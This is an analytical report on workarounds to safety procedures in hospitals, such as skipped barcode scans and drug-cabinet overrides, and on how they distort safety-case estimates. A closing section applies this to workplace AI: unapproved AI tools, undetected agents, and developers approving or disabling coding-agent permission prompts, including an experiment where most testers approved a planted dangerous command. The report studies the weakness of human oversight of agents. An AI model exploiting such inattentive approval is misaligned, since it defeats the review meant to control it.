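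This can happen without barcodes or computers. *An exploration of workarounds and their perceived impact on antibiotic stewardship* (Mula, Human and Middleton, 2019) describes two medical wards at a referral hospital in Malawi, where two nurses typically looked after 60 patients. To save trips to the drug trolley, one nurse stayed beside it and signed for the antibiotics while another went round giving the injections. When there was not enough of a drug for everyone, nurses gave 1 g instead of the prescribed 2 g and recorded the full dose. A doctor reading that chart could conclude that the drug had failed, when the patient had received only half the prescribed dose.

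Error reports can be unreliable for similar reasons. Debono and colleagues cite a study in which nurses worked around the duty to report errors by redefining what counted as an error. For example, a nurse who had forgotten to sign for a drug might get the chart back the next day and add the signature. A hospital could then record too many checks and too few errors, and each set of figures would seem to confirm the other.

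Logs can also make care look worse than it was. When a London nurse could not scan a damaged wristband and confirmed the patient's identity another way, the system recorded an overridden alert. Discounting every log by a fixed percentage therefore does not help.

A safety case can allow for low coverage if its authors know about it, either by adding a second check or by openly accepting the higher risk. If the records are false, the authors have no reason to do either. After an accident, investigators may also rule out mistaken identity because the log shows a matching scan.

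### One bypass, several safeguards

Safety cases often rely on several safeguards in a row, so that if one misses an error, the next may catch it. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors together miss only 1%. This calculation fails if one workaround can bypass both. If people bypass the pair in 5% of uses, the share of errors that gets through is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or about 6%. Adding a third such check would lower the calculated share to 0.1%, but the actual share only to about 5%, because the same workaround would bypass all three.

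The barcode system has this weakness. Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, break its protection down into four parts:

- The nurse confirms that the wristband belongs to the patient, for example by asking for a name and date of birth.
- The nurse scans the wristband, which opens the patient's record.
- The nurse scans the drug, and the system compares it with the record.
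- The nurse does all this for one patient at a time, before giving the drug, and pays attention to alerts.

If the nurse does not confirm the patient's identity and the wristband is wrong, the next two checks still succeed. The wristband scan opens another patient's record, and the drug matches that record. The procedure nominally includes three checks, but the two scans cannot detect the error that the skipped question was meant to catch.

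Other workarounds remove several protections more directly. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* (Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues, 2017) mentions staff who switched a records system to its emergency mode when there was no emergency, which skipped its security checks. In Malawi, nurses often gave injections that someone else had drawn up. Nurses prepared very large batches, once 200 vials at a time, and one of them admitted that it was easy to mix up the drugs. Once a syringe was filled, the nurse giving the injection could not easily check the drug or the dose, and the signature on the chart was not evidence that either was correct.

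Time pressure can also disable safeguards that are technically independent of each other. On a busy evening, one nurse may skip the scan and a colleague may sign as second checker without coming to the bedside.

AI systems can also lose two safeguards at once, as when one setting switched off both the filters and the logging on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The maker of an AI scribe for hospitals might count two safeguards against a wrong dose: the software highlights passages where the recording was unclear, and a doctor reviews the draft. If the doctor files the draft without reading it, both safeguards fail, because the doctor doesn't see the highlighting.

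### When following the procedure does harm

Departing from a procedure is sometimes safer than following it, contrary to the assumption in the calculations so far. The 2013 review by Debono and colleagues lists cases in which nurses departed from procedure to protect patients. Some gave a drug early because it would otherwise have been hours late, and others grouped their tasks so that a patient could sleep. In one hospital's prescribing system, orders to start and stop a drug looked alike, so nurses stamped "STOP" on the paper chart. But nurses using the same system also wrote new dose times on paper without entering them in the computer, which increased the risk of error.

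Blijleven and colleagues give the example of overriding an alert to get a critical drug to a patient sooner. They also mention doctors who deliberately ordered the wrong drug because the resulting alert would suggest the right one. In London, nurses sometimes gave a different form of a drug from the one prescribed so that the patient would not miss a dose.

The doctors in Malawi worked around their own guidelines, which called for two antibiotics for severe pneumonia, each given four times a day. One doctor expected that on such understaffed wards the patient might get only two doses of each, and so preferred a drug given once or twice a day. Choosing a drug for convenience may work against the hospital's efforts to use antibiotics carefully, which Mula and colleagues were studying. But following the guideline could have left the patient with much less treatment than prescribed.

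These examples are plausible, but there is little evidence of benefit. None of the 58 studies in the 2013 review had measured a positive effect of workarounds on patient safety. *When do workarounds help or hurt patient outcomes?* is a later attempt to measure both benefit and harm. Tucker and colleagues surveyed 4,741 nurses at 63 American hospitals about workarounds on their wards and about "operational failures", such as missing supplies. They compared the answers with 21,965 checks of patients for pressure injuries (bedsores), which nurses can often prevent by turning patients regularly.

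Workarounds had no clear overall association with pressure injuries. But on wards where supplies and equipment rarely failed, patients had more injuries when nurses used more workarounds. On these wards, a one-standard-deviation increase in workarounds, roughly the difference between an average ward and one in the top sixth, was associated with about a 50% higher risk of injury for a patient. On wards with frequent failures, the association was reversed, but it was small and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.55).

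The study therefore supports the claim that corner-cutting does harm, but it does not establish that working around a failure helps. It is also observational. Tucker and colleagues adjusted for nursing hours and for how well managers responded to concerns, but a ward that cuts corners despite good supplies may have other problems. Bedsores are also a different outcome from drug errors, so the 50% cannot be used for *h2* in a barcode system.

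The consequences can also fall on people other than those who skip the step. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* gives the example of doctors who put information in a separate note because the system has no suitable place for it. This saves them time but takes more of their colleagues' time, and it could endanger the patient if a colleague misses the note.

Lichtner and Dowding suggest judging a workaround by whether it "nullifies" the system's protection. If a patient's wristband has come off, the nurse can scan it from the bedside table after asking for the patient's name and date of birth. This breaks the rule, but every check still takes place. Scanning the drug after the patient has swallowed it does nullify the protection, even though the log will show a complete set of scans.

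Their test also shows that strict compliance doesn't catch every error. If a doctor enters an order in the wrong patient's record, the nurse can scan everything correctly and the system will approve the drug. One nurse in an earlier study described spotting such orders by knowing the patient. A nurse who has learned to trust the scanner may be less likely to question these orders.

A safety case author could apply the same test to each known workaround and give each its own value of *h2*, instead of treating all departures as equally dangerous. For some workarounds, such as the scribbled prescription for a once-daily antibiotic, *h2* may be lower than the risk of following the procedure. In those cases, forcing staff to comply would reduce *q* but make patients less safe.

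## Which changes reduced workarounds in hospitals

Hospitals have tried to reduce workarounds in four main ways. They have removed obstacles that led staff to skip steps, given staff regular feedback on how often they followed the procedure, restricted or penalised departures from it, and programmed software not to continue until staff completed a step. Feedback has the strongest evidence, because one trial compared wards that received it with wards that did not. Overrides fell by half or more in studies of removing obstacles, but those studies had no control group. Very few studies of any of the four approaches measured whether patients came to less harm.

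### Feedback on scan rates

At one London hospital trust, nurses scanned about 0–20% of doses, depending on the ward. *Raising the barcode* (Grailey, Brazier and colleagues, 2024) tested whether weekly feedback would raise the rate. Five wards received feedback for 18 weeks from August 2021, and the other 14 wards were controls.

According to Scan4Safety's *Research shows simple feedback dramatically improves NHS staff engagement with barcode scanning*, nurses helped to design the feedback on barcode scanning, and senior staff delivered it with some friendly competition. The messages praised achievements instead of pointing out failures. The feedback fitted into the usual ward handovers and cost almost nothing.

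Grailey and colleagues used a difference-in-difference analysis, which subtracts any change on the control wards from the change on the wards with feedback. This should cancel out anything that affected the whole trust equally, such as a software update. They estimated a gain in scanning of 23.1 percentage points, from an average of 15.0% of doses to 38.1%. The gain was 26.3 points in the first six weeks, and then scanning levelled off.

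By the end of the trial, nurses on these wards still scanned fewer than 40% of doses, short of Grailey and colleagues' target of 95%. The five wards covered a range of specialties and scan rates but were not randomly selected. The trial was also too short to show whether nurses would keep scanning for a year, or after the feedback stopped.

The gain is unusually large for feedback. *Using report cards and dashboards to drive QI* (Ivers and Barrett, 2018) cites a Cochrane review in which audit and feedback raised how often care followed guidelines by a median of 4 percentage points. It adds that a very large effect in a non-randomised study can be too good to be true. The control wards make the London result more credible than most, and wards that scan 15% of doses have a lot of room to improve.

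*Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* describes a London neurology ward where barcode scanning increased after the ward began its own campaign. From July 2019, a senior staff nurse promoted scanning under the slogan "we scan because we can", gave staff regular feedback and recognised those who scanned most. By July 2020, drug scanning had risen from under 20% to over 55%, and wristband scanning from 30% to 75%. Scanning declined on the other four wards in the study.

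The campaign involved more than feedback, because the senior nurses also asked their colleagues what was wrong with the system and tried to get it fixed. Nurses elsewhere in the trust told the researchers that someone caring for several patients could not be expected to sort out faulty hardware and software, and that managers should do it.

These results come from one ward, which the researchers picked partly because its scan rate already looked different from the others. The campaign ran until September 2021, more than a year after the data end. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* warns that the improvement may be hard to sustain without the campaign.

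In a trial with 40 hospital medical teams, some teams had a dashboard that updated daily and a weekly meeting about their results, while the others got emails twice a month. The first group met a combined measure of good discharge practice for 79.3% of patients, compared with 63.2% for the second. After the weekly meetings stopped, the two groups did not differ significantly.

### Reports, repairs and named lists in California

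A 167-bed community hospital in central California combined feedback with repairs and, later, pressure on individuals. From April to September 2018, its nurses scanned 81% of drugs before giving them. The hospital wanted to reach 95%, the rate recommended by the Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit that measures hospital performance. It proceeded in three stages:

- **October 2018.** Nursing managers began to receive scan rates for every ward each week instead of each quarter. The hospital also set up a standard route for reporting and fixing drugs that would not scan. Scanning rose by 8 percentage points.
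- **February 2019.** The hospital started a four-month competition, and the weekly reports began to include the number of unscanned doses. Scanning rose by another 5 points.
- **July and August 2019.** The pharmacy began to send managers the names of staff with more than nine unscanned doses in a week. The number of people on this list fell from 26 to 4 in less than six months.

The scan rate reached 95% and stayed around that level for the 17 months that the hospital tracked it. The number of unscanned doses fell from about 5,700 a month to about 1,750, even though the hospital was giving more drugs by then.

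The hospital invited the competition's best scanners to a party, along with the two people who had reported the most drugs that would not scan. Rewarding those reports addresses a problem Tucker and Edmondson identified, that nurses tend to get past an obstacle without telling anyone who could remove it.

The named lists are harder to defend. The limit of nine unscanned doses took no account of workload, and the staff on the list gave an average of 56 doses a week, compared with 38 for everyone else. A nurse who missed ten of 56 doses would be on the list with a scan rate of 82%, while one who missed nine of 38 would not be, despite a rate of 76%. The lists began after scanning had risen by 13 of the eventual 14 points, so they cannot explain most of the rise, though they may have helped to keep the rate up.

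The project had no control group, and the emergency department never reached 90%. The scan rate came from the software's records, so it could include scans of taped copies, and the named lists gave staff a reason to use such copies. The hospital received no complaints about the lists, but it did not survey the nurses.

### Removing the obstacle

New equipment can make the prescribed procedure easier than the workaround, as with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate. A "smart" pump contains a library of drugs with dose limits, but if it isn't linked to the patient's record, the nurse has to enter the prescription by hand and can bypass the library. When the pump is linked, the nurse scans the barcodes, then checks and accepts the prescribed settings that the record sends to the pump. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* (Giuliano,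 Mahuren and Balyeat, 2023) cites research in which the link removed about 86% of the keystrokes.

Parkview Health, a group of 11 hospitals in the American Midwest, linked its infusion pumps to its records in November 2017. By October 2022, the annual rate of manual overrides had fallen from 2.6% to 0.36%. Nurses' edits to the settings fell from 1.27 to 0.18 per 100 infusions programmed.

Besides connecting the pumps, Parkview assigned a nurse to monitor how staff used them, retrained people who kept bypassing the library, and labeled every pump with a code that opened training videos. Overrides rose again during the pandemic, when temporary nurses arrived and doctors began to use treatments that were not yet in the library. This suggests that connecting the pumps would not have kept overrides low on its own.

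The monitoring also revealed new obstacles. After recent software upgrades, staff complained that prescribed rates no longer appeared on the pumps. The upgrades were the cause, but this explanation was dismissed until the pump data showed more than 900 failures in two weeks, compared with 80 to 90 over the previous two months. Without the data, nurses might have gone back to programming pumps by hand, and managers could have mistaken this for carelessness.

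Two of the three authors work for Parkview, and their study had no control group. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis* (Sanchez-Piedra, Heyerdahl-Viau and colleagues, 2026) found only five eligible studies of links between pumps and records. All five also lacked a concurrent control group, comparing only results before and after the change, and the reviewers rated them all at serious risk of bias. The studies mostly measured how staff used the pumps and seldom measured patient outcomes.

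Hospitals have also removed obstacles around automated dispensing cabinets, the locked, computerised cupboards that store drugs on a ward. A cabinet normally releases a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order. In an emergency, a nurse can override this requirement and take the drug at once. *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides* (Paterson, Manning and Schmidt, 2022) found that overrides in one children's emergency department were often not for an urgent need.

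The American Hospital Association's *Lean Six Sigma Reduces Risk of Medication Errors* (2016) describes a small hospital where staff overrode the cabinets 5.9 times a day in early 2014. A project team traced the overrides to bottlenecks at busy times. The hospital made a pharmacist and extra trained staff available at those times and finished introducing electronic ordering. Overrides fell to 2.8 a day.

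The account does not adjust for the number of doses given, so a quieter period could explain part of the fall. It also comes from an awards scheme, where hospitals rarely submit their failures. But at another hospital, override dispensing fell by 58% after it introduced electronic ordering, and the average time from entering an order to verifying it fell by 76%. Together, these results suggest that nurses often overrode the cabinet because they were waiting for an approval. The second hospital switched from manual to electronic data collection at the same time, which makes its figures less reliable.

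There is much less evidence on log-ins. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* reports that hospital staff shared their log-in details when they were short of time or had no computer nearby. Tap-in badges could save time, but they would not make more computers available. No published trial seems to have tested whether badges reduce sharing.

Smartcards can also create a new workaround. *Locked the Car, Why Not the Computer* found that 20% of unoccupied computers in a hospital still had a smartcard in them. Anyone who sat down at one of these computers might be able to work under the cardholder's name, as if the cardholder had shared a password.

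The scanning equipment probably matters too. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology*, clinical pharmacists at a children's hospital said that working barcodes, enough scanners and an automatic reading mode made scanning easier. They also thought scanning could save time by replacing a colleague's manual double-check. These were opinions from focus groups, which did not measure scan rates.

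### Fewer and better alerts

An alert that is usually wrong is also an obstacle, because it takes time to dismiss. On the ward Barakat and Franklin observed, the barcode system gave 14 warnings, and only one concerned a real error. The others had causes such as a half-tablet dose or a product the system did not recognise.

*The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* describes a hospital that found some dose limits in its pumps' drug library too strict and changed them to reduce both unnecessary alerts and the temptation to bypass the library. In another study, the alert rate fell from about 4% to 1.16% in the three months after the introduction of a new pump. A lower alert rate is an improvement only if the remaining limits still catch dangerous doses, since removing all the limits would also eliminate the alerts.

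Override rates for prescribing alerts vary so much that design probably makes a difference. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, prescribers overrode between 2.1% and 87.1% of alerts about drugs for older patients. Some of these alerts were evidently worth following, or at least easy to follow.

Making alerts less intrusive may reduce overrides only temporarily. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* examined prescribing software designed to interrupt doctors as little as possible. Doctors overrode 61.9% of its alerts, a low rate compared with earlier reports, but the rate rose over 18 months. It rose most among the doctors who received the most alerts, and more among trainees than among senior doctors. This fits the idea that people learn to dismiss frequent alerts even when each is only a small interruption, although doctors who receive many alerts may also differ in other ways.

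### Restrictions and forced steps

Few studies have separated the effect of restrictions from that of other measures. *Implementation of Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) Initiatives* reports an attempt to do this in the surgical intensive care unit of an American veterans' hospital, over 60 weeks from January 2019. The hospital taught nurses one-to-one about cabinet overrides, introduced an override list and restricted nurses' access to the override function.

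The researchers used an interrupted time series, which tests whether the level or trend of a measure changes when an intervention begins. Overrides fell clearly after the education and stayed lower. The list and the restrictions had no clear effect overall, although the restrictions reduced overrides for infusions of the strong opioid fentanyl, the item nurses most often took by override. From November 2019, the monthly override rate for all drugs fell from 7.63% to 2.90%.

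This does not prove that restrictions are ineffective, because the education seems to have come first and left fewer overrides for the later measures to prevent. It is also unclear why education worked. Some nurses may have learned when an override was justified. But nurses who were spoken to privately about overrides also learned that somebody was reading the log, which might have been enough to change their behaviour.

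Another kind of control is a forced step, where the software will not continue until the user has done something. One was introduced after RaDonda Vaught, an American nurse, used the override function on a drug cabinet and took vecuronium, which paralyses muscles, instead of the sedative Versed. The patient died, and in March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of negligent homicide.

According to ECRI's *Call to action*, searching a dispensing cabinet with only two to four letters of a drug's name can bring up several similar names, and staff have picked the wrong one. The recommended remedy is to require at least five letters. American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets* describes how a children's hospital system in Texas tested this rule. In simulations, nurses took an average of 11 seconds to complete an override, and 65% managed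 without help with the spelling. The others preferred to ask a colleague rather than use the printed list of names, and asking could cause a delay if the colleague can't spell the drug either.

The project team did not measure whether nurses made fewer errors. It exempted operating rooms and anaesthesia carts from the rule because staff there work quickly. Other hospitals that switched on the longer search have reported trouble with typing and spelling mistakes, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

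The five-letter rule is meant to make it safer for nurses to override the cabinet, not to stop them from doing so. In the residual risk formula, it is intended to reduce *h2*, the rate of errors outside the usual procedure, and does little to reduce *q*, the share of uses outside that procedure. This is sensible when some overrides are necessary, as in an emergency.

Forced steps that leave users almost no workaround can harm patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies and found that almost all reported better prescribing. But in one study, an alert made it almost impossible for doctors to order the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic, and four patients who needed immediate treatment had to wait.

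In the study by Barakat and Franklin, nurses also faced a forced step: they had to scan the barcode on a patient's wristband before giving drugs. The study compared two surgical wards in the same London hospital, one without barcode scanning and one that had introduced it four days earlier. Nurses checked the identity of 35 of 47 patients (74%) on the ward without scanning and all 43 on the ward with it. Drug rounds took an average of 68 minutes on both wards, so the extra identity checks did not obviously slow the nurses down.

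Even so, a workaround appeared within weeks. Infection rules barred nurses from taking the computer cart into side rooms, so for three patients they scanned a barcode sticker in the medical notes. Three different nurses did this, which suggests it was already becoming normal practice. All three checked the wristband by eye, so the patients were still protected.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The wards treated different kinds of patients, and the second ward had also received carts with larger drug cabinets. The only observer, a pharmacy student, watched just the 8 a.m. round, on ten weekdays per ward. Scanning was also still new on the second ward.

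The maker of an AI scribe could disable the "approve" button until the doctor has scrolled to the end of the draft. This would stop doctors from approving a draft they had not opened, but they could still scroll through it without reading it.

### How far hospitals can assign the credit

| Source | Response | Measure | Before | After | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grailey and colleagues | Weekly feedback | Drugs scanned | 15.0% | 38.1% | 14 other wards |
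| *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* | Ward campaign, including attempts to fix problems | Drugs scanned | Under 20% | Over 55% | Four other wards |
| Californian hospital | Weekly reports, repairs, competition, named lists | Drugs scanned | 81% | 95% | None |
| Giuliano and colleagues | Pumps linked to records, monitoring, training | Manual overrides | 2.6% | 0.36% | None |
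| American Hospital Association | More staff at busy times, electronic ordering | Cabinet overrides per day | 5.9 | 2.8 | None |
| *Implementation of Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) Initiatives* | Education, override list, access limits | Cabinet override rate | 7.63% | 2.90% | None |
| Barakat and Franklin | Required wristband scan | Patients identified | 74% | 100% | "Before" and "after" are different wards |

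The size of these changes is a poor guide to which response works best, because the hospitals started from very different rates and measured different things. Most of them also introduced several responses together, so their results apply only to the combination.

In the Californian project, the weekly reports and the repair route for faulty barcodes began in the same month, so their effects are difficult to separate. Scanning rose by 8 points. Nurses may have scanned more because of the reports, or more of the drugs may have become scannable.

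The same hospital had a second target: nurses were to reassess a patient's pain within an hour of giving an opioid. Its software had blocked nurses from recording a reassessment during the first 30 minutes. In October 2018, the hospital shortened this wait to five minutes for opioids given into a vein, and started weekly reports on reassessments too. The share of reassessments recorded on time rose by 29 percentage points during this stage. Nurses could now record a check made 20 minutes after an intravenous dose, so some of the increase may reflect checks they were already making.

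Introducing changes in sequence helps only a little in separating their effects. The competition in California followed the reports, so its 5 points could include a delayed effect of the reports. A hospital group could instead start each change on different wards at different times and keep some wards unchanged for comparison. Grailey and colleagues came closest to this, but their feedback combined senior messengers, competition and praise, so the trial can't show which of these mattered.

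The evidence still supports a rough order of preference, starting with removing obstacles, because this makes the procedure easier to follow and gives staff no new reason to hide what they do. Feedback can then draw attention to the procedure and reveal new obstacles. The London trial suggests that compliance may stall at a low level with feedback alone, whereas the neurology ward and the Californian hospital reached higher rates after they also tried to fix what staff complained about. This comparison is only suggestive, since the wards differed in many other ways. The case for named lists and restricted access is weaker. Forced steps suit checks that are quick and almost always possible, and they need a safe exception for when the check is impossible.

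A safety case that relies on any of these measures also assumes that the hospital will continue them. A scan rate measured during a campaign is evidence of coverage only for that period. If the nurse who runs the campaign leaves, the rate could fall within months.

### Higher compliance and less harm

A higher scan rate benefits patients only if the extra scans catch errors that would otherwise have reached them. The Californian hospital is one of the few that reported both scan rates and harm to patients. In the year after the project began, harmful drug events linked to errors in giving drugs fell by 17%, or about 25 events a year, judging by the hospital's estimate of the money saved. Because nurses were giving about a sixth more doses, the fall per dose was probably closer to 29%.

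The fall in harmful events is encouraging but smaller than a simple calculation would predict. If a proper scan stopped 90% of errors, and unscanned doses were no riskier than others, raising the scan rate from 81% to 95% would cut errors by almost half. The fall may have been smaller because scans stop fewer than 90% of these errors, or because some of the new scans were of copies. The count of harmful events may be unreliable, and without a control group the hospital cannot rule out other causes for the fall.

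Harm can also fall substantially while compliance stays poor. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* (Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues, 2021) studied six wards of a Dutch university hospital where nurses began scanning drugs at the same time as a pharmacy machine began packing oral drugs in single-dose bags. Each bag carried the drug's name, strength and barcode, and the pharmacy attached a patient's bags for the next 12 to 24 hours to a ring.

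Observers watched nurses give drugs before and after the change. The share of doses with an error fell from 19.5% to 15.8% (adjusted odds ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.96). Potentially harmful errors fell proportionally more, from 44 in 1,490 doses (3.0%) to 5 in 1,630 (0.3%). Yet nurses scanned the patient's barcode for only 13.6% of doses and the drug's barcode for 55.9%.

Scanning is unlikely to explain the whole fall in harmful errors. If these errors were spread evenly across doses, a check on 56% of doses could prevent at most 56% of them, but they fell by about 90%. The packaging probably prevented some, since a nurse who picks up a labelled single dose is less likely to give the wrong amount. The two sets of observations were also almost two years apart and the study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

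In the hospital's own comparison, errors affected 13.0% of scanned doses and 19.5% of unscanned ones, and all five potentially harmful errors involved unscanned drugs. But 30 of the errors among unscanned doses were omissions, and a nurse who forgets a drug will usually not scan it either. Without omissions, the error rates are roughly 13% and 16%. Scanning can't detect a drug given too fast, an error that rose from 3.4% of doses to 5.1% after the change.

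Jessurun and colleagues conclude that the combined system made care safer but that nurses need to scan more. The result supports the order of remedies in ISO 14971, which puts safer design ahead of protective measures and instructions. A correctly packed single dose gives some protection even when the nurse skips the scan, so a safety case that relied on the packaging would need to assume less about what nurses do.

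## How people at work bypass rules on AI tools

Most of the evidence on how people bypass rules on AI tools at work comes from interviews, surveys, public bug reports and software companies' usage data. It is newer and less direct than the evidence on barcode scanning, where researchers can watch nurses on a ward and compare what they do with the written procedure. The evidence on AI tools covers two main practices, which are using tools that the employer has not approved and letting an approved tool act without checking what it is about to do.

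### Unapproved tools at Australian infrastructure operators

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people from 27 organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Ten of the organisations were in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications. Most participants were executives, senior managers or heads of digital and AI work. Their organisations must meet strict security laws, so shadow AI might seem less likely there than in an ordinary office.

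Participants from 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI, the use of unapproved AI tools, as common. One estimated that 80 or 90% of people did it, although this was an impression and not a count. Participants had noticed it among office workers, operational staff, developers and managers, and among administrators who could install software. One admitted preparing a technical report with an unapproved tool. The remaining organisation had observed no shadow AI, which it credited to blocking unapproved tools early in ChatGPT's rise.

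Staff mostly used public chatbots for ordinary desk work, such as drafting and summarising documents, preparing slides, looking up regulations and getting help with code. Participants gave several reasons:

- The tools saved time. They were also cheap or free, and many people already had them on their phones.
- Approved tools cost money and arrived late. Some organisations work in planning or regulatory cycles of four or five years.
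- Internal data sat in old, disconnected systems, including databases from the 1980s, and public tools seemed better at making sense of it.
- Executives encouraged experiments with AI before the organisation had settled its rules.
- The rules were unclear, and training rarely covered shadow AI.

Many of these are obstacles the organisation created, like the missing wristbands in hospitals. But the participants were leaders explaining why other people broke the rules. A leader can see that an approved tool arrived late, but only the engineer who pasted a spreadsheet into a chatbot knows whether the delay was the reason.

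Many organisations had introduced an approved tool, most often Microsoft Copilot, and participants thought this reduced the risk. But in several organisations, staff were already using ChatGPT before any policy existed, and some continued afterwards. Participants noticed this particularly where the approved tool lacked a feature or was harder to get. The interviews cannot show how much of the continued use was habit and how much was a sensible response to a worse tool. A better approved tool would reduce only the second kind of use.

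### Lost control and missing records

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe three ways in which shadow AI weakens an organisation's control:

- **Data leaves approved controls.** Staff put engineering drawings, spreadsheets, regulatory submissions and internal surveys into public chatbots. In one case, they shared code that contained personal information, which was a privacy breach.
- **AI features in approved software go unassessed.** Suppliers switch on new features after the organisation has assessed the product, and staff find new uses for it. One participant gave the example of an AI analysis that reveals a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule.
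- **Nobody can reconstruct what happened.** Some technically skilled staff set up their own AI systems, which may keep no logs, and other people use personal devices. If a passage in a regulatory document turns out to be wrong, the organisation may have no record that a chatbot wrote it.

An auditor who looks only for rule-breaking would miss a feature that a supplier has added, because staff can use it without breaking any rule they know of.

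The researchers inferred some of the risks from gaps in the organisations' controls instead of hearing about them directly. For example, only one participant mentioned that an employee could deliberately use a chatbot to take customer data out of the company.

Nobody reported a major incident. At one organisation, software that checks for sensitive data leaving the network raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, but several participants called the breaches they knew of minor. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues think the lack of visible harm is dangerous, because it leads leaders to tolerate the practice and put off changing the rules. A nurse who has used a taped barcode many times without incident may reason the same way.

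### Unapproved agents

An AI agent carries out a task itself, for example by editing files and running programs, instead of only answering questions. As of April 2026, none of the Australian leaders had seen staff using agents without approval. They described people chatting with a model and deciding for themselves what to do with the answer.

This is weak evidence that there were no such agents. One participant said that colleagues had built their own AI systems for searching internal documents, and that managers found out only when the builders wanted to share them. An agent on one developer's laptop could go unnoticed for just as long.

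Organisations appear to have incomplete records of the agent software on developers' computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a vendor's figures for nearly 10,000 developer environments. In 43% of them, the developer ran two or more AI coding tools. About half of the developers had installed at least one "MCP server", a program that gives an AI tool access to other software or data, and the vendor found some of these outside the company's central inventory. Some companies let developers choose their own tools, so a program missing from the inventory is not necessarily forbidden. The figures make unapproved agents likely but do not show how many there are.

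Unapproved AI agents are also hard to detect. *Detecting Shadow AI* tested a detector on 12 artificial agents on one Windows computer. It found every agent in most runs, but only about one scan in three detected an agent that ran occasionally. An hourly scan that finds nothing is therefore poor evidence that a laptop has no agent on it.

### What surveys add

Surveys ask employees about their use of unapproved tools because interviews with leaders cannot establish how many use them. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, in which 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI. Employees who regularly used AI at work relied more on free public tools (70%) than on tools from their employer (42%).

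Neither the 44% nor the 61% measures the share of staff who use shadow AI. An employee can break a policy with an approved tool, for instance by giving it confidential data, or hide permitted use, perhaps because colleagues might think less of the work. The 61% is larger than the 58% of employees who used AI regularly, so it must either include occasional users or be a share of AI users only.

Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed 518 American health workers online in December 2025, half of them care providers and half administrators. Forty percent of respondents had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work, and nearly 20% had used one. One in ten reported using one for direct patient care. Half cited a need for faster ways of working, and some providers cited curiosity.

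The 40% does not mean that 40% of health workers use such tools, because many colleagues can notice the same user. To answer accurately, respondents also had to know which tools their employer had approved, but only 29% of providers and 17% of administrators were aware of the main AI policies. Some may have used an unapproved tool without realising it or wrongly assumed that a permitted tool was forbidden. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical software to hospitals, so it stands to gain if they replace unapproved tools with approved ones.

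All of these figures come from what people said about themselves or their colleagues, and employees have reasons to keep quiet about breaking rules. The surveys show that the practice is too common for a hospital or company to treat as an exception, but they do not give a figure that a safety case could use for a particular workplace.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

Approved tools also have prescribed procedures. A coding agent writes and tests software using the files and commands on a developer's computer. Before it takes certain actions, such as changing a file or running a command, it may ask for the developer's permission through an approval prompt. This prompt has the same role as a doctor's review of an AI scribe's draft. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products it analysed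 in April 2026.

Approval prompts in AI coding tools take time because a single programming task can trigger dozens of them. Developers can get past them by approving without reading or by switching them off. An auditor can find the changed setting if a developer switched the prompts off, but can't tell from the record whether a developer read a prompt before approving it.

Products have often given users few options between these extremes. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from two companies in May and June 2026. Four relied at least partly on frequent prompts. Some could also use a second AI model to review actions automatically, but users could see and control little of how it decided. In one agent, the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance or turn off the prompts.

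### How closely people read the prompts

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners what they do when a permission prompt appears. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. (The figures total more than 100%, so some people chose more than one answer.) A third said they had become less careful over time.

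Practitioners also said they paid more attention when the risk was higher. When an agent wanted to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges, 76.6% said they checked more carefully, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If so, the prompts they leave unread should be mostly harmless, although they have to read a prompt to know that it is unusual. The interviews also suggest that deadlines stop people from checking as carefully as they intend to. One developer described having three hours to deliver something, reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it.

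Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through their own contacts, social media and online forums, and did not watch them work. The answers are therefore self-reports, and people tend to rate their own habits favorably. Of the respondents, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, far more than said they read the requests carefully.

Usage data avoid this problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for the company's coding agent:

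| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a plan that the agent put forward | 39% of plans |
| Wrote a rule that approves certain commands in advance | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Switched prompts off at some point, or chose not to be asked again about commands | 62% of users |
| Started with prompts switched off | 25% of interactive sessions |

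The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of a bypass by itself, because a perfectly careful developer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. The contrast with plans is only slightly more informative, because developers may reject a plan they consider safe when they would prefer a different design. The last two rows of the table are better evidence, because they cover cases where no prompt appears, so developers have no chance to reject the request.

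Anthropic also measured attention more directly in an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

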